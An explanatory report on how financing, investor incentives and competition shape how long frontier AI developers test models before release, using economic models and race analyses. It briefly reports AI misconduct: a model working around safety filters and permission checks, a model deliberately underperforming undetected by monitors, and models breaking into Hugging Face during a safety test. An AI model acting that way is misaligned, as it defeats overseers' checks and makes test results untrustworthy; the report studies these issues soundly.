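# How investor and corporate risk appetite affects safety testing before AI models are released

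## What testing before release involves and who decides how much is enough

OpenAI released its flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026. SecureBio, an outside group of biosecurity testers, received the model on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the launch (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). OpenAI decided that this testing, together with its own checks, was enough.

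Companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier developers, check each new model for dangerous or harmful behaviour before offering it to users. Each company must decide when to end this pre-deployment testing and launch. Further testing costs money and gives competitors time, but it also leaves fewer flaws for the public to find. The evidence on how far investors' and companies' willingness to take risks shapes this decision comes from economic models, experiments, other industries, company documents and the accounts of people involved, and most of it is indirect. No known study directly measures how the terms of a company's financing change the time it spends on tests.

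### From a trained model to a launch

Testing begins before training ends. A developer saves snapshots of a model during training and tests several of them, partly to see how its abilities are changing. When developers release a model, they publish a report on its tests and protections. One such report, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (one model with tighter and looser safeguards), bases its final risk rating on the version Anthropic intends to release and on the trend across earlier snapshots.

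Most of the first tests are automated sets of questions and tasks that produce a score. On two long virology tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, and Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as notable. Once such a test exists, running it again on a new snapshot is quick, so skipping it would save little time. Building new tests when the old ones become too easy is slower. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that, according to Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, a properly hard cybersecurity test would require buying unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 apiece.

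Then people attack the model, a practice called red teaming. For GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model that handles speech, more than 100 outside red teamers worked in four phases from early March to late June 2024. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that ten people tested an early version, 30 took part in the second phase, 65 in the third, and 65 in the last, which used release candidates in a real phone app. Red teaming is hard to speed up but easy to cut, as are uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. Anthropic says it may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results would probably not change its risk assessment. That is sensible if the company is right about the model, but it has to judge that without the trial's results.

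Outside evaluators usually test a model when it is nearly finished, in the time left before its launch date, so any earlier delay shortens their testing unless the company moves the date. Anthropic ran most of its tests on Fable 5.1 in-house, though outside testers' findings feed into its launch decision.

The developer also builds safeguards. It trains the model to refuse certain requests, adds separate filters that block dangerous exchanges, and monitors use. These safeguards need testing too, and the Astra case shows why developers need time to fix flaws and test again. With the outer filters switched off, the first variant that SecureBio tried refused only 2.1% of requests for help in evading the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. Earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. SecureBio reported this on 30 October, OpenAI supplied a new variant, and that one refused every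 request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so OpenAI was repairing a backup layer. If SecureBio had received the model only a week before launch, it might still have found the flaw, but there would have been little time to fix it and test again.

Review and approval come last. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's written rules on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs, judges how much risk remains and advises on whether the model is "safe enough to deploy". The company's leadership, which is also responsible for revenue, can accept or reject the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. A company can shorten this step without changing any test, either by giving reviewers fewer days with the results or by going ahead before all the results are in.

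### Why days are a poor measure of depth

The useful quantity is testing depth: how likely the tests are to find a serious flaw if there is one. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, offer a simple way to think about it. Put dangerous abilities on a single scale of severity. Let $y^*$ be the threshold that worries the company and $y_t$ the model's true level, somewhere above it. Let $r(u)$ be the sensitivity of the available tests at each level $u$. The probability that testing reveals that the model has crossed the threshold is then

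$$P = 1 - \exp\left(-\int_{y^*}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right).$$

If an AI model is one unit past the threshold, tests with a sensitivity of 1 across that stretch catch the crossing about 63% of the time. A sensitivity of 2 raises this to about 86%, and a sensitivity of 0.1 lowers it to under 10%. The formula does not include testing time, so an extra two weeks helps only if testers use it to raise $r$ in the range that matters, and repeating easy tests adds nothing. The probability of detection also grows as the AI model moves further past the threshold, so weak testing will tend to find a danger late rather than never. The formula is a simplification because real dangers do not line up on one scale, and Bova and colleagues concede that putting accurate numbers on real tests will usually be difficult.

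Besides testing time, a test's sensitivity depends on the tester's access to the model, which is probably the most underrated factor. A model that refuses a dangerous question may still be able to answer it, so a tester who sees only the finished product can wrongly conclude that it lacks the knowledge. SecureBio received a variant with its biological safeguards removed, and Anthropic took several of its biology scores from a version without harmlessness training for the same reason. Other outside testers share a single connection with a cap on use, and some complain of having only days, according to Axios. A week of such limited access may well reveal less than two days of full access.

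Computing power matters because some bad behaviour is rare. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and caught the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored completions. If the rate were one in 10,000, a thousand independent test runs would miss the behaviour about nine times in ten, and a tester would need roughly 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in a simulation to compare GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor. Testing on that scale costs money even when it takes little calendar time.

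The range of risks tested and the skill of the testers matter separately from the time spent. A month of biology testing, for example, reveals nothing about hacking. When three chemistry experts rated how much help Mythos 5.1 gave them, two found it as helpful as a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it zero, so if Anthropic had hired only one of them, the result would have depended on which one it chose.

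More testing of every kind may still miss problems if a model behaves differently when it is being tested. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform on purpose without its monitors detecting it. The model had been told to do so, and the company's other tests rated it as better behaved than its predecessor. Still, the finding makes a clean test result weaker evidence that a model is safe, however long the testing took.

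Finally, somebody has to be able to stop the release. Finding a flaw protects people only if the company can fix it before launch or the launch can be delayed. In September 2026, OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised security concerns, according to Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). Outside testers generally cannot stop a release. They depend on companies for access, and "you have to stay on their good side", as Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation organisation METR, told Axios. Companies do not always bind themselves either. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve developers' written rules on which abilities call for which tests and safeguards. Nine of the twelve set conditions for halting a release, and only seven committed to drawing out a model's full abilities during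 tests.

### Risk appetite and the sources of pressure

Tests can estimate a danger, but even if they were perfect, someone would still have to decide whether to accept that danger and launch. That decision depends on risk appetite, which is the amount and kind of risk that a firm or an investor chooses to accept in pursuit of a return. Developers seldom use the term, but their policies include the idea in phrases like "acceptable levels" of risk or risks "sufficiently minimized". With Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from a misbehaving model from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents, and still released the model.

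People who read the same test results can disagree about how much is enough. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released that met the company's "High" threshold for helping to improve AI systems. OpenAI judged its added monitoring and alignment checks adequate. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a close reading of the system card, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) praised the company for admitting the rating but doubted that the measures would hold when they were most needed.

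A company may test a model only briefly for at least three reasons, which look alike from outside. Its investors may want revenue or a higher valuation soon. A rival may be about to launch something similar. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's 2025 rules left room for releasing a model with "critical risk" if another lab had already released a comparable one. Finally, its managers may think the danger is small, and would test just as briefly with no investors and no rivals. The right remedy depends on the cause. Having patient investors will not slow a company that fears its competitors, and a company running out of cash would still rush a release even if its competitors agreed to slow down. The causes also reinforce one another, because investors value a developer partly by its position relative to rivals and tend to back founders who share their tolerance for risk.

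Different kinds of investors have different incentives. Venture funds buy stakes in young companies and make their money when they sell those stakes, often after several more rounds of fundraising. A successful launch just before a round raises the share price. These funds expect many of their companies to fail and a few to earn enough to cover the losses, which encourages risk-taking at each one.

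Cloud companies that invest in AI developers, as Microsoft has in OpenAI and Amazon and Google have in Anthropic, gain in two ways. Their stake rises in value, and the developer and its customers rent their computers. Each week that a release is delayed, they miss out on some of that income. But a cloud company that sells the model to its own business customers also risks its reputation if the model fails.

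A chip maker like Nvidia, which has invested in several developers, cares less about which of them launches first, because it gains when any release draws users and pushes the others to order more hardware. Shareholders in listed companies such as Alphabet or Meta can sell the day after a disappointing launch. These companies also have other businesses, so a postponed model threatens a smaller share of their profits than it would at a firm that sells only AI.

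These incentives are reasons to look for investor pressure on testing, but they are not evidence that a particular investor asked for a shorter test.

### Releasing gradually, and testing earlier

A reasonable argument for releasing a model before testing is exhaustive is that some flaws appear only when millions of users try things no test team would think of. A company can therefore learn more from a limited release that it watches closely than from more weeks of internal testing, provided it can tighten safeguards or withdraw the model when something goes wrong. OpenAI calls its version of this approach iterative deployment. It gave GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers before extending them to others. Anthropic released its first Mythos-class model only to cyber defenders and providers of critical software, and made wider release conditional on safeguards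 that could reliably prevent misuse.

The argument is strongest for harms that are small, visible and reversible. It is weak for rare catastrophes, and it doesn't apply to models whose weights (the numbers that make them run) anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies. A limited release also exposes users and bystanders to some of the harm through which flaws are found. It suits investors because it can bring in revenue and publicity at once. An engineer who wants field data and a shareholder who wants sales may ask for the same launch date, so their motives are hard to tell apart afterwards.

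Another objection to long testing before launch is that safeguards are needed earlier. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test. No member of the public was using them. Axios quoted Marius Hobbhahn, head of the evaluation company Apollo Research, as writing, "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." He argues that a capable model with bad aims can do damage during training or internal tests. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that models in development may not yet have finished their safety training, which is a reason to take his concern seriously.

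OpenAI now runs some of its checks earlier. GPT-6 Astra had to pass an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, before staff could use it. In September 2026, OpenAI also argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. The company had paused training of its most advanced models the week before.

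Companies may face more financial pressure against stopping when a safety check comes during training than when it comes at launch. Halting a training run can delay every model that builds on it and leave very expensive computers idle, while holding back a finished model delays only one product. Pauses during training are also harder for outsiders to observe. They can count the days between a tester's first access and a release, but they seldom learn how long a company paused training or whether it considered pausing.

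## How financing changes the amount of testing a firm chooses

Each extra week of testing costs a developer money but also saves it some, and the company's financing can change both amounts. A simple economic model illustrates this. Its numbers are invented because developers do not publish the real ones, and the firm in it cares only about money.

### When it pays to stop testing

Suppose that a new AI model has a serious flaw with probability $q$. If the flaw is there, testing finds it at a rate of $m$ per week, so the chance that testers still haven't found it after $t$ weeks is $e^{-mt}$. The firm repairs the flaw if testers find it. If they miss it, the firm suffers a private loss of $L$, meaning the part of the harm that falls on the firm and its investors. Each week of delay costs the firm $c$ in revenue, market position or funding. A firm that sets its launch date in advance then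 faces an expected cost of

$$C(t) = ct + qLe^{-mt}.$$

Testing for slightly longer costs $c$ per week and saves $qmLe^{-mt}$ per week. The saving shrinks over time, because a flaw that testers are going to find has probably turned up already. The firm does best to stop when the cost of more testing equals the saving:

$$c = qmLe^{-mt} \quad\Rightarrow\quad t^* = \frac{\ln(qmL/c)}{m}.$$

Suppose $q = 0.2$, $m = 0.5$, $L = \$5$ billion and $c = \$100$ million. The best testing time is then 3.2 weeks, which cuts the chance of launching with the flaw from 20% to 4%. The table shows the effect of changing one value at a time.

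| Change | Best testing time | Chance of a missed flaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 weeks | 4% |
| Investors can lose only $1.5 billion | 0.8 weeks | 13% |
| A rival triples the cost of delay | 1.0 week | 12% |
| Testing becomes twice as fast | 2.3 weeks | 2% |

With faster tests, the firm spends almost a week less on testing and launches a safer model, so a short testing period isn't in itself a sign of carelessness. The chance of a missed flaw at the best stopping point is $c/(mL)$, which does not depend on $q$, so a firm with a more suspect model should test for longer but will launch at the same level of risk. If $qmL$ is less than $c$, the firm does best not to test at all. With the starting numbers, that happens when it stands to lose less than $1 billion.

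The formula comes from software engineering. *Online Optimal Release Time for Non-homogeneous Poisson Process Software Reliability Growth Model*, by Nagaraju and Fiondella, credits it to a 1980 paper by Okumoto and Goel, which used the expected number of bugs in place of $q$ and the extra cost of repairing a bug after release in place of $L$. *The Oracle's Gambit*, by Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), applies a similar trade-off to AI. It models a developer who gives cyber defenders a new AI system before attackers can use it, and who weighs the protection this provides against the cost of delaying the public release. A higher cost of delay shortens the defenders' head start. The paper is about early access rather than testing, but the cost of delay has the same effect.

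### When someone else bears the loss

Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, a rule known as limited liability. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains how such limits weaken the incentive to take care. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm can pay only $30,000, so they have no more reason to avoid causing $100,000 of harm than $30,000. In a larger example, an electricity company with $100 million in assets considers building a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. The company may build the plant when it shouldn't, and then spend too little on making it safe.

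Shavell proves that if firms must pay for any harm they cause, those with assets below some threshold will take no care, and above it care rises with assets. The testing model shows the same pattern. A firm with less than $1 billion in assets does no testing, one with $1.5 billion tests for 0.8 weeks, and one with $5 billion tests for 3.2 weeks.

The problem is milder under a negligence rule, which excuses a firm that took proper care. Suppose a court would excuse any firm that had tested for the full 3.2 weeks, at a cost of $322 million in delay. A firm with $1.5 billion would still test for only 0.8 weeks and risk liability, at an expected cost of $281 million. But a firm with $1.9 billion would test for the full 3.2 weeks, even though it could pay for less than half of a $5 billion loss. This result depends on the court knowing how much testing was proper, which is hard to judge for a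 new technology.

Small AI companies fit Shavell's description well. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) gives the example of startups that sell AI legal help, whose possible liability far exceeds their assets and is often limited further by contract. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked whether the developers of the underlying models could pay $20 billion in damages, roughly the most that commercial insurers might cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon almost certainly could, but many startups plausibly could not. These figures date from 2025, however, and the largest startups earn far more now.

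Even so, Trout was surprised to conclude that inability to pay is probably not the industry's main problem. Trout doubts that the heads of OpenAI or xAI would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. This is a guess about two people, but it is a fair reason not to explain everything through $L$, since a founder who badly wants to be first may barely consider the size of a possible claim.

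Debt can also reward risk-taking. In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) study how a company's mix of debt and shares affects the people who run it. They observe that nobody would lend $100 million to a business whose owner had put in $10,000, because the owner would have a strong incentive to gamble with the borrowed money while risking very little of their own.

Suppose a developer owes its lenders $1 billion. If it tests thoroughly, it will be worth $1.2 billion for certain. If it launches early, it has an even chance of being worth $2 billion or $200 million, an average of $1.1 billion. Launching early is worse overall, but the owners get only what remains after repaying the lenders. That is $200 million if the developer tests thoroughly and $500 million on average if it launches early. Launching early reduces the lenders' expected repayment from $1 billion to $600 million.

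Lenders can protect themselves by charging more interest or attaching conditions to the loan. Jensen and Meckling stress that limited liability moves risk to someone else without removing it, and that creditors charge for taking it on. A bystander harmed by a faulty AI model has not agreed to take on that risk in return for payment or protection.

### How investors' terms move the launch date

Venture funds rely on rare successes to cover their losses. In *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014) studied American startups that first received venture money between 1985 and 2009. About 55% ended at a loss. Only 6% returned more than five times the money invested, but they produced about half of all gross returns. Even skilled investors struggle to predict which startups will succeed. At one successful fund, the correlation between the partners' first scores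 and the eventual returns was only 0.1.

Venture funds can lose only their stake and may gain many times that amount, but they don't always want a quick launch, because a serious flaw can ruin a company's chance of a huge success. In the model, a bigger prize raises both $c$ and $L$, and if both rise in proportion, the best testing time stays the same. Venture money shortens testing when delay threatens the prize more than failure does. This could happen when customers are choosing a supplier now and the company could survive an embarrassing flaw later.

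Venture investors often hold preferred shares with a **liquidation preference**, the right to get their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything from a sale or winding-up. Suppose an investor paid $1 billion for a fifth of a company. In a sale, the investor can take the first $1 billion or convert to ordinary shares and take a fifth of the price, which is better only above $5 billion. The investor therefore gets $1 billion at any price between $1 billion and $5 billion and has reason to be cautious. If this investor replaced the lenders in the earlier example, the sums would be the same, so the founders would gain from launching early and the investor would lose. When a company is worth little more than the preference, its founders and staff, who usually hold ordinary shares, therefore have a stronger reason to gamble than the investor does.

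Startups also tend to get their money in stages. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf explain in *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation* that investors can hardly learn a new venture's potential except through a series of investments. In an example from Kerr and colleagues, a project costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000, so it would lose money on average. If an early experiment succeeds one time in ten, and success raises the project's chances to 10%, the project becomes worth trying as long as the experiment costs less than $89. Staged funding therefore encourages informative tests, but mainly tests of whether the product will make money. A safety test matters to these investors only if the flaw it looks for would lower the company's value.

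A milestone payment can shorten testing if it depends on launching by a certain date. With the model's starting numbers, launching after two weeks instead of 3.2 raises the firm's expected cost by only $46 million, because the costs and savings of testing nearly balance around the best date. The firm would therefore launch at two weeks if waiting longer meant losing a payment worth more than that. The chance of a missed flaw would then rise from 4% to 7%. Investors could instead make the payment depend on a clean report from an outside evaluator. This would encourage the firm to test properly, but also to look for a lenient evaluator.

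A company's runway is the time before its cash runs out. Suppose a company is worth $4 billion to its owners, and each week of delay adds five percentage points to the chance that it collapses before it can raise more money. That adds $200 million to the weekly cost of delay, and the best testing time falls to 1.0 week, the same as when a rival triples that cost.

Trout describes a model by Evans and Gilpatric (2017) in which owners want the firm to survive because they would also lose its future profits if it failed. If poor earnings are the main threat to survival, firms take even less care than their limited assets alone would lead them to take. If the main threat is a ruinous claim for damages, they may take more care than is efficient. The pattern is less regular for firms that depend on one big launch, as some AI startups may well do.

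A **convertible note** is a loan that turns into shares, typically at the next funding round and at a lower price than new investors pay. If the note falls due before that round, its holders can demand repayment, so an approaching due date acts like a short runway. The holders' interest in the launch depends on the note's terms. With a 20% discount, each dollar lent becomes $1.25 of shares whatever the company's valuation, so these holders mostly want the round to happen soon. Other notes have a valuation cap, so they convert as if the company were worth no more than a set amount. With a cap of $5 billion and a round at $10 billion, each dollar lent becomes $2 of shares, so these holders gain directly from a launch that raises the valuation before the round.

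An approaching stock-market listing raises both the cost of delay and the cost of failure. As with a funding round, a successful launch just beforehand can raise the share price, but a scandal can stop the sale, so the listing could lead to more testing or less. The timing of a flaw's discovery also matters, because existing shareholders usually have to wait some months before selling. If they expect half of the loss from a missed flaw to appear only after they have sold to unsuspecting buyers, their private loss falls to $2.5 billion and their best testing time to 1.8 weeks. They would then care more about flaws that show up immediately than about those that emerge slowly.

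The same reasoning applies beyond listings. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that economic theory predicts that firms will spend too little on safety when harm comes long after the decision and is hard to estimate.

### What makes longer testing worthwhile

Large cash reserves encourage testing because the company has more to lose from a claim and can delay a release without fear of collapse. A company with a good reputation could also lose future sales, even if no court awards damages. In the economic studies that Trout reviews, reputation partly makes up for customers' inability to judge safety, but less so as competition grows. Developers also share a reputation to some extent. A disaster at one could frighten customers away from all of them, and the careless company would bear only part of that loss.

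Shareholders with varied investments may bear some of the wider damage. Suppose a missed flaw would cost other companies $15 billion, and the developer's owners hold a tenth of those companies. Counting this harm adds $1.5 billion to the owners' loss and lengthens testing from 3.2 weeks to 3.7. If they also own shares in rival developers, they lose less when one developer overtakes another, so delay costs them less.

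Such owners may not be able to get the testing they want. A 2024 forum post, *Determining the power of investors over Frontier AI Labs is strategically important*, calls investors' power over AI developers unclear and expects it to vary by company and type of decision. Gad Weiss, a legal scholar writing for the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI), argues that investors can have a lot of influence without formal control because startups need their money and computing power. Weiss also warns against assuming that limits on investors' profits make them more careful. Profit-seeking owners support safety mainly when it protects the value of their shares, and a profit cap gives them less value to protect.

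Some customers will pay for reliability. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a single AI provider that sells to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers bad legal advice. The provider decides how much to invest in safety and then bargains with each firm over the fee. Safer AI saves the firms money, so they will pay more for it, and the provider gains from safety even though it bears none of the accident costs. But the firms keep part of the savings, so the provider may still invest less than would be best for the industry as a whole. The model covers only everyday errors, not catastrophes such as a cyberattack on strangers, which a travel agency has little reason to pay extra to prevent.

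### What the model leaves out

The most serious omission is harm to outsiders. Suppose a missed flaw costs the firm $5 billion and everyone else $15 billion. If the firm had to count the full $20 billion, the best testing time would be 6.0 weeks and the chance of a missed flaw would fall to 1%. Part of the cost of delay also falls only on the firm. When a late launch just shifts sales to a rival, the public may lose very little. But users lose the benefits of a good product while they wait, and the firm may not count all of that either.

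Firms do not always release too early. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models a software company that can learn of bugs and repair them after release. The published version explains that a large market encourages companies to release early and repair later, because preparing a patch costs about the same however many copies it repairs. Yet a monopolist in the model releases later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. When a competitor enters, the company whose product customers value more releases earlier and with more bugs than the monopolist, then spends more on patches. This reasoning, like the case for gradual release, applies only to flaws that a company can fix after release.

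Finally, nobody knows $q$ or $m$. *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (2016) explains a rule that Dalal and Mallows published in 1988 for testers who don't know how many bugs a program contains. The testers estimate how many remain from the pace of discovery, and stop once further searching costs more than it is likely to save. In a simulated program with 1,250 bugs, the rule ended testing after 82 days, with 989 bugs found and the remaining 261 correctly estimated. But this works because there are many bugs to find. A team looking for one rare and dangerous flaw may find nothing for weeks and be unable to tell whether the AI model is safe or the tests are weak.

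Early estimates can be misleading even when there are plenty of bugs. Nagaraju and Fiondella applied the 1980 formula to a real record of 397 software faults, updating their estimates as the faults appeared. Releasing the software when the formula first indicated release would have cost about 21% more than releasing it on the best possible date. Waiting for roughly 40 more updates would have cut the excess to 0.3%.

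Overly optimistic founders test even less. A founder who puts the chance of a flaw at 10% when it is really 20% will test for 1.8 weeks and launch with an 8% chance of having missed it. One who thinks the tests work twice as fast as they do will stop after 2.3 weeks, believing the chance is 2% when it is really 6%. Founders can make either mistake without pressure from investors. Trout considers overconfidence common in a young industry with many venture-backed startups.

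## Models and experiments on competition between developers

The testing-time formula treats a rival as a fixed addition to the cost of delay, but real rivals react to each other. If one company cuts its testing from four weeks to two, its competitor has a reason to cut too, and both may end up launching riskier models without either gaining ground. Economists and AI researchers have modelled such races, and a few have run experiments in which people are paid to play them. Nearly all of this work concerns how quickly and carefully companies develop AI, not how long they test before a launch. It is still relevant to testing, because rivals can catch up while a company tests.

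### Trading safety for speed

The best-known model is in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016). Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest $c - s$ wins. Its AI works safely with probability $s$. Otherwise it causes a disaster, and every team scores 0. A team scores 1 if it wins safely and $1 - e$ if a rival does, where enmity $e$ is how much the team minds losing. When $e = 1$, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

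Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the strongest leads the next by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the runner-up can overtake it only by going below $s - \Delta$. That pays if $s - \Delta$ is more than $(1-e)s$, which is what the runner-up can expect from letting the leader win. To stay in front, the leader can therefore be no more careful than

$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e},$$

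unless its lead is larger than $e$, in which case it can take every precaution. With a lead of 0.2 and $e = 1$, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If the teams minded losing only half as much, the leader could double its safety and still win.

Adding teams makes a narrow lead more likely. If capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1 and $e = 1$, going from two teams to five cuts the average gap between the best two from a third to a sixth and raises the chance of disaster from 67% to 83%. The danger shrinks when teams' capabilities differ more, because the best team is usually far enough ahead to take precautions without losing its lead. Investors can also affect $e$, since those who own shares in several developers care less about which one wins.

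Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that risk rises as teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own. A team that doesn't know where it stands chooses a level of safety suited to an average race, but two teams that know they are evenly matched drop almost all safety precautions. This effect may not be general. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that teams compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut corners on safety when they learn they are close.

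Two assumptions limit how well this model applies to testing. Each team chooses its safety level once, so no team can slow down after seeing a rival do so. And, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, the disaster hurts every firm equally. When an ordinary release goes wrong, the careless company bears most of the commercial loss and may lose customers to rivals, which gives it a reason to test that the model omits.

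### When both firms would rather slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slowing frontier development so that safety work could catch up. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), published the same month, examines when firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them.

Their model has two firms, each of which chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) at every moment. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed $g$ between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once it is above the threshold, a disaster can strike at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard (the rate at which disasters strike) may grow as the more capable firm moves further above the threshold.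 Each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profit at rate $\alpha$, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers it at the smaller rate $\beta$. Both firms discount future profits at rate $r$.

Suppose the two firms start level, exactly on the threshold. If both pace themselves, advancing at speed $g$, their profits grow at rate $g(\alpha-\beta)$ with no risk. Each dollar of current profit flow is then worth

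$$P = \frac{1}{r - g(\alpha-\beta)}.$$

If both race, profits grow at the faster rate $\alpha-\beta$, but a disaster may end them. Fudenberg and Koh sum up that risk in an effective hazard, $\lambda$, which is the constant hazard that would reduce the value of racing by the same amount. Racing is then worth

$$R = \frac{1}{r - (\alpha-\beta) + \lambda}.$$

Pacing is at least as good when the denominator of $P$ is no larger than that of $R$, and this simplifies to

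$$\lambda \ge (1-g)(\alpha-\beta).$$

The right-hand side is the extra profit growth the firms get from racing. Pacing is better for them when the danger costs them at least that much.

A firm that slows down alone loses growth of $(1-g)\alpha$ and recovers none of it. If its rival slowed down too, the firm would recover $(1-g)\beta$, because the rival's progress would reduce its profits less. This difference produces three regions. An equilibrium here is a pair of plans where neither firm can do better by changing only its own.

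| Effective hazard | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ | Racing; lasting joint pacing from a level start is impossible |
| Between $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ and $(1-g)\alpha$ | Both racing and pacing |
| Above $(1-g)\alpha$ | Pacing; constant racing is no longer an equilibrium |

In one of the paper's examples, $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$, $r = 3$ and $g = 0.5$, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. With an effective hazard of 0.9, pacing is worth 0.400 and racing 0.345, but a firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets only 0.340. Both firms would therefore be better off pacing, but each does better by racing if it expects the other to race. In this middle region, the outcome depends heavily on what the firms believe about each other, so a promise that the rival trusts could change it.

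If the hazard grows as the race goes on, an impatient firm, meaning one with a high discount rate, is harder to keep at a safe pace because it gives less weight to the dangerous later stages. This is the model's closest link to finance, since investors who need their money back soon would raise a company's discount rate. If safety is already far behind at the start, the leading firm races on because it would lose too much by waiting for the threshold to catch up.

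Companies often have stronger models in-house than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival can't see the model. A firm that secretly races can build up a lead before its rival responds. Pacing fails at any delay in the lowest region, survives only short delays in the middle region, and survives any delay in the highest. With the numbers above and a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing is worth 0.40. Secretly racing is worth 0.38 if the delay is 0.3 units of time, so pacing survives, but it is worth 0.41 if the delay is a full unit, so pacing fails. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could benefit from letting an outside evaluator such as METR monitor their internal progress.

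Openness protects safety in Fudenberg and Koh's model but reduces it in *Racing to the precipice*. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once, so learning that a rival is close can only push them to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh's firms choose repeatedly, so a firm that knows its rival is watching has a reason not to cut corners. Developers release new models every few months, which is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model. But there are more than two developers, and it is harder to punish one for cutting corners when several others would gain from the punishment.

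### How much of the hurry comes from the contest

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race between three developers using illustrative numbers. Each developer sets aside a fixed 5% of its computing power for safety research and chooses how to split the rest between making models more capable and serving customers. The race runs from a model that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Slower progress gives safety research more time to make each later step less dangerous. A developer that finishes earlier has better odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any developer wipes out all three.

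| | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, with no reward for arriving first | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule sets one research share for all developers and aims to maximise their joint payoff. It cuts capability research from 50% of computing power to 0.06%. The developers still finish in 69 months because the model assumes that their computing power doubles every six months.

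To explain the gap, Gan works out how much an extra month's delay must reduce the cumulative hazard before a developer will accept it. For a racing developer the answer is

$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi,$$

where $N$ is the number of developers, $r$ the monthly discount rate, $\kappa$ the effect of a month's head start on the odds of winning, and $\pi$ the prize's share of the industry's final value. With Gan's numbers this comes to 8.3% a month. Impatience accounts for 0.25%. Another 0.5% arises because each developer counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, which is an externality. The contest for the prize supplies the other 7.5%. Under a common rule, a reduction of 0.25% is enough, because moving everyone's arrival date together leaves the odds of winning unchanged.

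The contest's share of the risk of catastrophe is harder to measure, because it depends on which of two causes Gan removes first. If Gan removes the contest first, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the way to the 6% under the common rule. If Gan first makes every developer count the whole danger, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39% of the fall from 75% to 6%. The two causes multiply each other, since a developer that counts a third of the danger responds three times as strongly to any reward for speed. The contest also explains less when the danger is lower.

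| Assumed chance of catastrophe at full speed | Contest's share of the gap, removed first | Removed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 91% | 39% | 65% |
| 25% | 69% | 20% | 44% |

None of these figures was measured. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing developers put half of their computing power into research, and then set the strength of the contest to produce that choice. The contest therefore accounts for whatever part of the choice impatience and the externality do not. No strength of contest produces that choice if the race would take less than about 13 months, or if the danger at full speed is below about 12%. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median estimates of 5% to 10% for the danger, but unlike Gan's figure, those estimates do not assume a race at full speed.

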